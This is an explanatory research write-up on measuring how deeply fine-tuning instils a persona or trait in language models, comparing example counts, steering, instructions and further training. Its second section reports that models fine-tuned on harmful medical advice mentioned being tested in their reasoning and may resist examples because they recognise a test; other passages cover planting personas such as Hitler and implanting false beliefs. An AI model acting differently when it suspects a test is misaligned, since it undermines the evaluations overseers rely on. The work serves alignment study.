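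Only 19% of the medical questions went unanswered, which is too few to hide a flip here, but the same share could hide one if the result were closer to the crossing point. Suppose that of 100 test questions, 45 bring out the trait, 36 bring out the opposite, and 19 get no answer. The trait appears in 56% of the answers given, but its share across all 100 questions could be anywhere from 45% to 64%, so we can't tell whether it has flipped. Leaving out the unanswered questions may also bias the result. In another of Kaplan's experiments, replies whose reasoning hit the token limit looked somewhat less well-behaved than those that finished on their own, though the evidence is weak.

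The examples also made the model more likely to mention being tested in its reasoning. It did so on 75% of questions after 100 harmful examples, 39% after 100 correct ones, and 11 to 15% in the ordinary case. A model may resist contrary examples because it recognises a test, in which case its resistance would show little about how deeply its behaviour was trained. Kaplan chose the list of phrases used to detect these mentions after seeing the data, so the figures are exploratory.

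Kaplan did not repeat the experiment with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether reasoning protected the model. His fine-tuned models provide evidence that it can. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and tested each copy with and without reasoning. The table shows how often they gave acceptable answers to the questions about resources and access.

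| Fine-tuning data | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 87.8% | 96.6% |
| 75% harmful | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| All harmful | 44.8% | 84.5% |

With reasoning off, the model trained only on harmful advice gives unacceptable answers slightly more than half the time, so it would take at least some examples of good behaviour to bring it back to even odds. With reasoning on and the same weights, it already gives unacceptable answers only a small minority of the time, so the count is zero.

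One of Kaplan's explanations also concerns layout. The fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so training may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. If so, a prompt that includes reasoning is unlike the training data, and the trait appears less often. Consistent with this, putting 256 tokens of repeated dots in place of the reasoning seemed to remove part of the fine-tuning's effect, though Kaplan is unsure of this result. The model's own reasoning removed clearly more, which suggests that its content matters too, perhaps because it restores some of the effect of earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would help test the layout explanation.

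Any report of a count for a reasoning model should therefore state the reasoning setting, including the token limit. In Kaplan's tests, 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the effect of the 75% harmful data. The count with reasoning off is a better guide to how fine-tuning changed the weights, because there is less reasoning to hide the trait before the model answers. To predict how the model will behave in use, the relevant count is the one taken with its users' settings.

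## Are familiar traits easier to flip than obscure ones?

The number of examples needed to reverse a trait also depends on the trait. In models without extra fine-tuning, a few examples are often enough to bring out a well-known character, while less familiar behaviours need many more or never appear. A familiar trait isn't necessarily easy to reverse once a model has been trained to show it, because contrary examples lead the model towards some other behaviour, and the number needed also depends on how familiar that behaviour is.

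### Two effects of familiarity

Salience can affect two terms in the formula for n\*. A familiar behaviour may have a higher prior because it appeared often in earlier training. Its examples may also be easier to tell from ordinary text. That raises the likelihood ratio, P+/P−, which is how many times more probable an example is under the new behaviour than under the old one.

Suppose the new behaviour has a prior of 0.01 and the learning efficiency, K, is 1. The starting odds against the behaviour are 99 to 1.

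With a likelihood ratio of 2: n\* = ln 99 / ln 2 ≈ 7

With a likelihood ratio of 1.2: n\* = ln 99 / ln 1.2 ≈ 25

The table gives the counts for other priors and ratios.

| Prior of the new behaviour | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 38 | 10 | 5 |

The ratio affects the count more than the prior does here. With a ratio of 1.2, reducing the prior from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the count by half, from 25 to 38. Raising the ratio from 1.2 to 2 cuts the count by almost three-quarters. Changing only the prior would require raising it from 0.01 to 0.23 to get the same reduction.

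A trait can be familiar without being distinct. Every chat model can answer politely, but one polite answer hardly shows whether the speaker is unusually polite or just an ordinary assistant. An invented character with a strange catchphrase is distinct but unfamiliar. The model can't predict the catchphrase until it has appeared in an example, so P+ is low for the first example and higher afterwards.

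### Famous characters and lists of birds

Berczi and colleagues found the widest range of results when they put different sets of facts in the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned.

| Facts in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Hitler's life | Llama 3.3 70B gives his identity in half its answers after about 6 facts |
| US presidents (Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt, Washington) | 40–60% of answers relate to the president by 32 facts |
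| The evil Terminator | Llama gives evil answers about 30% of the time by 32 examples; GPT-4.1 does so 44% of the time after 1 |
| German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names | Essentially no shift by 90 facts |

Their explanation is that examples work best when a single "broad concept" accounts for all of them. A birthplace in Austria, a taste in music and a set of daily habits all fit one man the model has already learned about. The names of cities, dishes or birds are less clearly linked to a particular speaker.

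Under the formula, the lists could have failed because the behaviours they point to have low priors or because each fact carries little evidence. A low prior alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Suppose the Hitler persona has a prior of 0.01 and takes over after 6 facts, and the discount exponent, α, is 0.5. If each bird name carried as much evidence as a fact about Hitler, a behaviour that had still not taken over after 90 names would need a prior below about 1 in 50 million, or below 1 in 10^30 with no discount. More likely, the names carry little evidence because an ordinary assistant might give the same answers, whereas it would not claim to have been born in Austria.

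However, Berczi and colleagues did not measure how familiar each concept was to the models, so their explanation is an after-the-fact interpretation. The presidents also fit it less well than Hitler does. Lincoln and Washington must be very familiar to any large model, yet after 32 facts only 40–60% of answers were related to them. The scores are not quite comparable, because the test for the presidents was whether an answer related to them, while the test for Hitler was whether the model gave his name and birthplace. Still, fame alone doesn't seem to predict how many facts are needed. That number also varies little among the nine personas in the follow-up by Kim, Berczi and Ududec, all of which took over within 3 to 10 facts.

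### The order of models can change

GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona more than Llama did, but it was much more susceptible to the Terminator persona. This experiment used the date as the trigger, because the Terminator is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With the 1984 date, GPT-4.1's share of evil answers levelled off at around 70–79%. With the 1995 date, both models gave evil answers only about 2–8% of the time, so the examples did not make the models evil in general.

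This reversal complicates any attempt to correct counts for learning speed. If the only difference were that GPT-4.1 learned more slowly from examples than Llama, it should have been slower with both characters. At least one of the other terms must therefore depend on the combination of model and trait. GPT-4.1 may start with better odds of playing the evil Terminator, or it may recognise him more readily from one line. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how strongly each persona was represented in the models' earlier training, but they did not test this.

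The evidence for the reversal is uneven. GPT-4.1's resistance to Hitler showed up mainly in identity scores that levelled off at about 90% and a smaller drop in alignment, rather than in a higher reported number of examples. The Terminator comparison instead uses the share of evil answers. A single example also shows the model how the prompt is laid out, which may explain some of GPT-4.1's quick response.

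### Traits the model already leans towards

Bigelow and colleagues chose their main personas because models rarely adopt them unprompted. They also tested traits with higher priors, such as an interest in science, an interest in music and a desire to create allies. (Their list of high-prior concepts also includes Machiavellianism, one of the five main personas, so the division is loose.)

In some cases, the probability of these traits rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than that of the others. A difference in priors alone should start the learning curve further along without changing its shape, so familiar traits may have a higher evidence rate, γ, as well as better starting odds. This evidence is weak, because a curve that starts high has little room to rise, which makes γ and α hard to estimate. If a model already shows a trait in more than half its answers, the number of examples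 needed to bring it out is zero, whatever the value of γ.

### Labels with new meanings

Their sentiment task is at the other extreme. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples to learn exchanged label meanings than to adopt a persona. The obvious explanation is that the exchanged meanings had a low prior probability, since training data contains a great many texts that use words such as "positive" and "negative" in the ordinary way and presumably very few that exchange their meanings.

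The likelihood ratio should work in the opposite direction. A sentence about rising profits with the label "negative" is very improbable under the ordinary meanings, so each example should count heavily against them. The difficulty may be that such an example also fits a third hypothesis, that the labels are random or mistaken. Only a run of consistent examples can separate a new rule from noise, and the formula for two behaviours doesn't include this third hypothesis. The model also has to learn three new pairings of word and meaning, so familiarity isn't the only difference between this task and adopting a persona.

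Tasks with two labels avoid the last problem. Krishna Kumar tested the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B on such tasks, first with no examples and then with eight examples whose labels were swapped. The table shows how often the model chose the true label in each case, and the change in log-odds.

| Task | No examples | Eight swapped examples | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 48.4% | 2.6 |
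| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 47.4% | 2.3 |
| Paraphrases | 69.2% | 44.7% | 1.0 |
| Hate speech | 66.4% | 53.7% | 0.5 |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 71.6% | −1.3 |

The model initially preferred the true labels most strongly on film reviews, but examples with wrong labels also shifted its preference most on that task, to just past even odds. On duplicate questions, examples with wrong labels made correct answers more common. The examples may have shown the model what kind of task it was facing, and this benefit may have outweighed the effect of the wrong labels.

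The difference may be partly because good and bad reviews are familiar opposites, which a model can easily recognise and reverse. A model that can barely tell whether two questions are duplicates can't reliably reverse its answers, however strongly it tends to follow the examples. These percentages therefore reflect ability as well as preference. Even so, they suggest that the behaviour with the strongest starting preference won't necessarily need the most examples to reverse.

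### The ordinary assistant as a destination

Most of the persona experiments move a model away from its ordinary assistant character. Contrary examples for a fine-tuned persona usually move the model back to that character, so the assistant is the *destination*, the behaviour the examples are meant to bring out.

The number of examples needed to reverse a trait can depend on which character replaces it, even if the original trait was trained to the same depth. Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives a pirate character odds of 50 to 1 over the ordinary assistant, and 5,000 to 1 over an obscure poet. If K is 1 and each example has a likelihood ratio of 2, the assistant becomes more likely than the pirate after about 6 examples, while the poet needs about 12.

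There is some evidence that models move easily back toward the assistant persona, without anyone supplying contrary examples. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models personas and followed them through long dialogues. The personas faded, and the models' answers to personality questions became more like those of the same models without a persona, especially in conversations about a task. The persona instructions were still in the prompt, since the dialogues were well within the models' context limits. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a failure in which an agent's identity reverted when its persona was no longer in the system-level instructions, even though the persona remained in the conversation.

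*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the return to the usual assistant manner more directly. The researchers copied the state of long coding sessions at several points and asked the copies unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that normally says it has no preferences might now choose Python. They tested one long session on 23 models. On a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower with that session as context than with meaningless filler of the same length. Inserting a short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured. The exchange consisted of a reminder of the model's identity and one demonstration of the expected format, each with a scripted reply.

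A count of about one would mean that models return to the assistant persona very easily. But the exchange combined an instruction with an example, and Ding and colleagues report that placebo controls point to a generic reset of the model's manner. The models had also drifted because of their prompts. A persona stored in the weights may be much harder to remove, as the Hitler persona was after five epochs of fine-tuning.

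How easily a model returns to the assistant also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to measure how assistant-like it is. Bounded tasks, technical explanations and how-to questions kept models close to the assistant. Requests for models to reflect on their own nature, emotional disclosures and some kinds of creative writing moved them away. The latest user message predicted a model's position better than its previous position did.

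The contrary examples in the Hitler experiment were about the speaker's body and life, and one of the test questions asked for philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs. Examples of ordinary technical help might restore the assistant sooner, although they give less information about who is speaking. If the latest message matters most, a persona that seems absent in response to a technical question could return in response to a philosophical one.

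Other destinations may be easy in one model and hard in another. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used activation steering to sort 53 traits in two models into those the model already shows, those that steering can bring out, and those that resist. Traits of a competent agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already present in both. General personality traits differed more. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of 19 could be brought out and none resisted. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, only 7 could be brought out and 4 resisted. (A nineteenth trait, "evil", could not be tested in the usual way because the model refused to write the examples needed to find its steering vector.)

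A model can resist showing a trait even when it has the concept. When Zeng and colleagues took a vector for "evil" from a less restricted version of gpt-oss-20b and applied it to the original, the average evil score of the original's answers reached about 62 out of 100. A trait that examples fail to bring out could likewise be familiar to the model but suppressed by its training. But Zeng and colleagues' results don't show that default traits are hard to reverse, because they steered only towards each trait, not systematically away from it, and a trait that already scores above 90 has little room to rise.

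### From bringing out a trait to reversing it

The formula applies both to bringing out a persona and to removing it, but the number of examples needed may differ. The strength of the evidence in a fact about Hitler depends on how much more likely the fact is to come from Hitler than from an assistant, while the strength of the evidence in an assistant's answer depends on how much more likely that answer is to come from an assistant than from Hitler. The second ratio could be higher or lower than the first, so we can't use the six facts that bring out the Hitler persona in Llama to estimate how many answers would remove it after fine-tuning.

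Familiarity may even have the opposite effect on reversal. Suppose, following the sum that Berczi and colleagues postulate, that the same fine-tuning adds 12 to the log-odds of a familiar trait whose prior was 0.01 and an obscure trait whose prior was 0.0001, and that K is 1.

| Trained trait | Log-odds before fine-tuning | After (D) | Count, ratio 2 | Count, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −4.6 | 7.4 | 11 | 5 |
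| Obscure | −9.2 | 2.8 | 4 | 2 |

If contrary examples are equally distinct for both traits, the familiar trait is harder to reverse because it began with higher odds. But contrary examples may be stronger evidence against a familiar character. Hitler would almost never say he has no physical body, while an ordinary polite answer is only weak evidence against a vague change in tone. With a ratio of 4 for the familiar trait and 1.2 for the obscure one, reversal would take 5 and 15 examples respectively. The assumption of an equal shift may also be wrong, since fine-tuning data could move a familiar trait further than an obscure one.

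No published comparison settles which effect is stronger. Berczi and colleagues tested reversal with one trained character, Hitler, and one destination, the ordinary assistant. The missing comparison matters because a fine-tuned model can have a trait that is almost impossible to bring out with examples in a prompt, yet a few ordinary assistant answers might be enough to remove it. In the original work on weird generalisation, for example, fine-tuning on such bird names changed a model's wider behaviour, although 90 of them in a prompt did not.

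## Do measures that use no examples rank depth the same way?

If N\* reflects the depth of training, it should rank fine-tuned models in roughly the same order as measures that don't rely on learning from the prompt. The simplest of these is D, which an experimenter can estimate from answers sampled with an empty prompt. But sampled answers can't separate two traits that both appear almost every time, so researchers also test whether a trait persists when they tell the model to drop it, push the model's internal state away from it, or train the model further.

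None of these methods depends on γ, but each depends on another rate, such as how readily the model follows an instruction or how far one training step moves it. These rates also differ between models.

### Telling the model to drop its character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) trained 11 personas into each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona is an AI assistant that is sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to the flourishing of humanity, or secretly malicious.

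The team produced each persona in four ways. The first two were activation steering and a system prompt containing about ten first-person statements of the character. The third, which they call distillation, trained the small model, using direct preference optimisation, to prefer a persona's answers, written by another model, to its own ordinary ones. The fourth, full character training, followed distillation with training on 12,000 texts the model had written itself, in which it either reflected on its character or talked to a copy of itself.

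They then asked 500 ordinary questions with each of eight added instructions to stop role-playing or to answer neutrally. A classifier trained on answers given without these instructions predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Its F1 score combines the share of a persona's answers that it identifies with the share of its predictions for that persona that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.09.

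The instructions often returned system-prompted models to the ordinary assistant. Steered personas held up much better than prompted ones in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models scored highest on average, and full training did better than distillation alone.

This test gives every model the same questions and challenges, with no examples of contrary behaviour to learn from. Its main confound is how well a model follows instructions. One of the eight instructions asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, so a model that follows instructions well will abandon its persona however strong the persona is. Another asks only for whatever "feels most like you", which a model with a deeply trained persona could follow by staying in character. The comparison with system prompts is also uneven, because an instruction to ignore earlier stylistic instructions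 directly cancels a system prompt but has nothing to cancel when the persona is in the weights.

The F1 score can't be turned into log-odds either. The classifier must choose one of the 11 personas, none of which is the ordinary assistant. The score therefore measures how well the classifier can tell the personas apart, and a faint trace of each may be enough for that.

Maiya and colleagues report exact F1 scores only for a different test, in which the original model answers a question normally and the fine-tuned model then receives the prompt "Tell me more".

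| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The ordinary answer in the conversation is in effect one contrary example, so these scores belong with the measures that use examples. They still allow a small comparison with the measures that use none, and full training ranks above distillation in both. But distillation used only single exchanges, while the later stage included 2,000 conversations of ten turns each. The fully trained models had therefore practised their personas in later turns, which could raise their scores after an ordinary first answer even if their preference for the persona had not grown.

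The classifier's scores also depend on the kind of text it reads. *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of ten of the personas with the same classifier. F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for chat answers, but between 0.29 and 0.55 for emails that the same models wrote while completing a task with software tools. The persona may be weaker in emails, or the classifier, which learned from chat answers, may be worse at recognising it there. Distillation alone scored lower still in emails, at 0.18 to 0.26, so the two stages ranked in the same order in both formats.

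### Scoring identity and values separately

In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues give a model a fixed set of 30 test items and have GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They use the results to compute two scores between 0 and 1.

*Persona-Adoption Depth* measures identity by combining how often the model identifies as the persona, avoids calling itself an AI, avoids admitting that it is playing a part, keeps the persona under pressure, and puts the persona before its role as an assistant. *Value Drift* measures conduct, and five of its six components cover either refusals of harmful requests or alignment. The table gives both scores for four ways of turning GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, with 32 samples per component.

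| Method | Identity | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, marker present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

By this standard, the system prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did, which surprised the team. The methods ranked in the same order when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers as a second judge. With Stalin as the persona, the system prompt again matched or exceeded plain fine-tuning on every part of the identity score, although fine-tuning shifted some of the values more.

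The separate scores can rank personas in opposite orders. Spiral, a persona that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for identity, higher than the fine-tuned Voldemort. Yet it refused all 40 harmful requests, and its alignment scores stayed above 90 out of 100. Spiral therefore ranks above Voldemort if depth means how firmly the model identifies as the character, but below it if depth means how much the character controls the model's behavior.

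Each score can also understate how fully a model has adopted a persona. Value Drift measures only movement towards harm, so a benign persona such as Marie Curie scores close to zero even when the model adopts it completely. The identity score counts any admission of being an AI against the persona, which makes sense for Voldemort but not for Maiya and colleagues' assistants. Their sarcastic Llama mocked a question by saying that it was just a language model and had no surprised face to put on. That answer is fully in character, but Personascope's rubric would count it against the persona.

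Every method is tested on the same items, so the scores are suitable for comparing copies of one model with one persona. But the scores are sensitive to how those items are worded, since several results collapsed when open questions were used.

### Why the two studies disagree about system prompts

In their tests, Maiya and colleagues found system prompts brittle, while Berczi and colleagues found them the strongest method. A reader of the Personascope post asked whether model size explained this conflict, since a 70-billion-parameter model may follow a system prompt much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. That is plausible, because Llama 3.3 70B adopted the persona almost as fully as GPT-4.1 when given a system prompt. However, the team fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so nobody knows how a fine-tuned Llama 70B would have compared.

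*Believe It or Not* provides some evidence that model size isn't the whole explanation. The study implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. It used either a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible, or fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents. Both versions of the model applied the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the model was instructed to answer from first principles, or another model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted version often gave the fact up, while the fine-tuned version mostly kept it unless it was blatantly absurd. The study tested factual beliefs, not personas, but its results show that a large model's prompted behaviour can be brittle too.

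The type of challenge probably matters more. Maiya and colleagues added an instruction against the persona to every question, and *Believe It or Not* used sustained argument. In Personascope, only one of the five parts of the identity score puts the persona under pressure, and the rest are mainly questions to the model about itself. Its system prompt also told GPT-4.1 to answer all later questions in character, which prepared the model for a request to step out of character. That instruction can't explain the whole result, because the prompt that gave only Voldemort's name still scored higher for identity than plain fine-tuning.

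The fine-tuning also differed. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens of training data for each persona in each model, much of it written in the persona's manner. The gated Voldemort model, like the Hitler model, learned from tagged facts about the character. Such facts teach a model who it is supposed to be, but give it little practice at answering ordinary questions in that role. The two studies may therefore have reached different conclusions partly because they compared system prompts with very different amounts and kinds of training.

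A single disagreement between N\* and one of these tests would therefore be weak evidence about whether N\* measures depth. N\* could agree with the ranking from an identity score but disagree with the ranking from an instruction to drop the persona, or the reverse.

### Steering the model away from the trait

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues also has a term for activation steering. If m is the strength of the steering and a is how far one unit of strength moves the log-odds, the full formula is:

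Log-odds of the new behaviour = −D + am + γN^(1−α)

With no examples in the prompt, N is 0 and the last term disappears. The behaviour flips when the remaining terms cancel:

am\* = D

m\* = D/a

Neither γ nor α appears in the result. Another advantage is that m\* is proportional to D when the two checkpoints being compared have the same a. If D goes from 4 to 6, the strength needed increases 1.5 times, while N\* increases 2.25 times when α is 0.5.

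But a now has the same role that γ had in the count. The table gives the steering strength needed for the three invented models from earlier, with α at 0.5, under two assumptions about a.

| Model | D | N\* | m\* if a is 1 in all three | m\* if a is 1 in the small model and 4 in the large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Large, lightly trained | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Large, heavily trained | 6 | 36 | 6 | 1.5 |

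If all the models respond equally strongly to their steering vectors, steering ranks the trait's depth correctly and the example count doesn't. If the large models respond four times as strongly as the small one, steering, like the count, wrongly ranks the trait as deepest in the small model.

We should expect the steering constant a to vary widely. Researchers usually build a steering vector by recording a model's activations on examples of the behaviour and on examples of its opposite, then subtracting one average from the other. Doubling the vector's length halves the constant needed, even though the model hasn't changed. To get similar steering effects, Maiya and colleagues needed constants of 0.7 in Llama, 4.0 in Qwen and 525 in Gemma, so the largest was 750 times the smallest. An experimenter can correct for length by rescaling the vectors, but can't easily correct for how well each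 one captures the trait.

Sometimes the vector doesn't capture the trait. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers of a model, and that it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Taken literally, m\* would be infinite for that model, even for a trait that a few examples could reverse.

Strong steering also breaks the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held up to a steering strength of 3 for some personas but only 1.5 for others. Beyond that, the probability of an in-character answer drifted towards one half, even with many examples in the prompt. One half is also the crossing point, so a model that steering has broken can look like one that has just flipped. An experimenter can call it a reversal only if the probability goes well past one half.

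*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise concludes that the usable range of steering strengths depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer, the model and how much damage to other abilities is acceptable. Reversing a strongly trained trait may therefore take more steering than this range allows. The experiment then gives only a lower bound on the steering needed, just as counting examples gives only a lower bound when the context window fills up before a trait flips.

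Steering and the count can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the weaker signal that Bigelow and colleagues suspect for narcissism halves both a and γ. If D stays the same, the steering strength doubles and, with α at 0.5, the count quadruples, so both measures would wrongly rank the trait as deeper.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The study varied the number of examples from 0 to 16 and, separately, the strength of steering to bring out behaviours of different breadth. The broader behaviours responded more readily to both. The two measures therefore aren't independent when the traits differ, so their agreement is more informative for checkpoints trained on the same trait.

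### Training the trait away

Further training can also measure depth. The experimenter trains the model on ordinary behaviour, tests saved copies with an empty prompt, and notes the step at which the trait appears in only half of the answers. If each step lowered the trait's log-odds by a fixed amount δ from a starting value of D, this would take D/δ steps. Because the prompt is empty, the model's ability to learn from its prompt doesn't directly affect the result, but its ability to learn from training and the experimenter's settings do.

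The learning rate has a surprisingly large effect. In one set of experiments, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters had to mention elephants when a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats when it was 1. Training used only prompts with the flag at 0, answered with elephants. The experiments measured how many steps it took before the model also mentioned elephants in half of the cases where the rule called for cats. Other versions used rules about language, formality or capital letters.

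With a learning rate ten times lower, 60 times as many steps would not have been enough in some of these experiments, nor 500 times as many in a few. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate therefore doesn't give a corrected measure, since that would require the lower rate to need only about ten times as many steps. Repeated runs of the same experiment also differed, by almost a factor of four in the worst case, so a twofold difference between two models could easily be chance.

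The behaviour studied was mostly obedience to a written rule, which the training never directly contradicted. If training directly contradicted a fine-tuned persona, how quickly the persona disappeared might depend less on the learning rate. But a low number of steps may mean either a shallow trait or fast learning, which is the same problem that γ causes for N\*. High learning rates also lowered the model's scores on tests of reasoning and instruction following, so a trait may disappear quickly partly because the training damaged the model more generally.

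The data and the training method also matter. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to stop them refusing requests or to shorten their answers. They then trained the models further on ordinary material. On average, the edit against refusals lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, but only 2% under reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from ratings of its answers. The same edit would therefore look shallow if tested with supervised fine-tuning but very deep if tested with reinforcement learning.

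Glass and colleagues also compared the weights before and after further training. On average, that training had undone only 0.4% of the original edit, even though much of the old behaviour had come back through other changes to the weights. A count of steps therefore measures how long the behaviour takes to change, which it can do while nearly all of the earlier training's effect on the weights remains.

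*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses further training in the other direction. It suppresses an unwanted trait, then tests how easily the trait returns when the model is trained on either the data that originally produced it or 6,000 reasoning examples not designed to bring it back. Copies of the model saved during this training show how far the trait has returned at each point. A suppressed trait might withstand one kind of data and not the other, so any report of a step count needs to name the data used.

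Counting steps and counting shots may even err in opposite directions when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models mostly learn more from examples in their prompts, which lowers N\*. In the small transformers of Arora and colleagues, larger models needed more fine-tuning before their preferences shifted. If larger models also need more fine-tuning steps to lose a trait, then of two models with the same D, the larger would look shallower when measured by shots and deeper when measured by steps.

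### Comparisons on the same models

No published study appears to have ranked a range of fine-tuned traits by shots-to-flip and compared that ranking with any of these measures on the same models. The gap isn't surprising, since fine-tuned character is largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book by Nathan Lambert, who also worked on *Open Character Training*.

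Bigelow and colleagues come closest to answering this for steering, because they varied the number of examples and the steering strength together in the same models. Their fits would yield both N\* and D/a for five personas in each of three small models, but they didn't report the fitted values or fine-tune the models.

The closest comparison with further training comes from Kaplan, who tried both prompts and fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning on, neither method moved the model's answers about resources and access to the crossing point. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound for each method, on one model, and there is no ranking to compare.

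## How could an experiment separate depth of training from learning ability?

An experimenter would need to vary training and learning ability independently and measure how the number of examples needed to reverse the trait changes. Saved checkpoints provide different amounts of training. The experimenter can't set learning ability directly, but it tends to rise with size within a model family, so using models of several sizes would vary it somewhat. The experiment would therefore cross three factors: model size, amount of fine-tuning and number of contrary examples.

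### Crossing size with training

An experimenter could fine-tune four models of different sizes from one open family on the same data, saving a copy of each at five stages. All 20 copies would answer the same test questions with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 contrary examples in the prompt. The experimenter would also measure how fast each copy learns something unrelated, such as arbitrary labels for which it has no starting preference.

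If learning ability dominates, the counts should follow each model's speed on the unrelated task and hardly change with training. If depth dominates, the counts should rise with training at every model size, and models with the same training should have similar counts. The table shows invented counts for each case, and for a mixture, with α = 0.5.

| What dominates | Small, light training | Small, heavy training | Large, light training | Large, heavy training |
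|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ability | 64 | 71 | 16 | 18 |
| Depth | 64 | 144 | 64 | 144 |
| Neither | 64 | 144 | 16 | 36 |

The mixed case is easier to read after taking logarithms of the formula for N\*:

ln N\* = (ln D − ln γ) / (1 − α)

If training changes only D, size changes only γ, and α is constant, their effects on ln N\* add. A plot of ln N\* against training then gives parallel lines, one for each model size. In the bottom row, heavier training multiplies the count by 2.25 in both models.

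Which factor seems to dominate also depends on the range tested. Learning ability will look decisive if the experiment compares models of 1 and 70 billion parameters at two neighbouring checkpoints, and depth will look decisive if it compares two similar sizes with very different amounts of training. Reporting how much the number of examples needed changes with each doubling of size or training is therefore more informative than saying which factor dominates.

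Knowing a model's size can't replace testing how fast it learns. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared 20 models' answers with no examples and with three. In the Qwen family, the examples helped the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion. Three examples are too few to measure a learning rate, but the result shows that inferring one from size would be unreliable.

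No published study appears to have run the whole design on a trait fine-tuned into ordinary language models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) varies two of the factors together, model size and number of examples, in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images as well as text. The models, which had 2 to 235 billion parameters, became more accurate with more examples, and the larger ones were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. Accuracy also rose in a comparison setting with no prior to overcome, so improvement in the other settings may partly reflect learning the task or its format.

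Arora and colleagues crossed all three factors, but in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. They report that fine-tuning changed the models' knowledge of the sequences at about the same point in models of every size, but changed the prior later in larger models. If traits behave this way, the same fine-tuning will produce a different D at each size, and the lines on the plot will not be parallel.

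Uneven original training can also distort the comparison, as it did when Arora and colleagues trained every model size for the same number of passes through the data. Experimenters can't correct for this in a commercial model family, because the developer has already decided how long to train each size.

### Why a rising count is not enough

The counts in the bottom row would be the same if D had stayed at 4 and heavier training had instead cut γ by a third in both models. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter needs a *control trait*, a tendency that the fine-tuning leaves alone. For a model fine-tuned to flatter its users, this might be a preference for tea over coffee.

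Suppose the control trait has D = 2, so it appears in 88% of answers. The table shows what would happen in the large model under three explanations.

| Effect of heavier training | Trained trait, empty prompt | Count for trained trait | Count for control trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference (D rises from 4 to 6) | 98% → 99.8% | 16 → 36 | 4 → 4 |
| Weaker learning from all examples (γ falls from 1 to 0.67) | 98% → 98% | 16 → 36 | 4 → 9 |
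| Weaker learning only from examples against the trait | 98% → 98% | 16 → 36 | 4 → 4 |

If the control count rises, the model has become worse at using examples in general, which is not depth. People use "depth" for both a stronger preference and a specific resistance to contrary examples, and the control can't separate the two. To separate them, the experimenter can sample 1,000 answers with an empty prompt. About 18 would lack the trait if D is 4, and two or three if D is 6.

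### Correcting the count

The control trait also makes it possible to compare models that learn at different speeds. For either trait, N\*^(1−α) equals D/γ. If γ and α are the same for both traits, dividing one equation by the other removes γ:

D(trained) / D(control) = (N\*(trained) / N\*(control))^(1−α)

The result is a *depth ratio*, the trained preference divided by the control preference. When α is 0.5, it is the square root of the ratio of the counts. Here is the correction for the three invented models from earlier, each with a control trait of D = 2.

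| Model | D of trained trait | Count for trained trait | Count for control trait | Depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| Large, lightly trained | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
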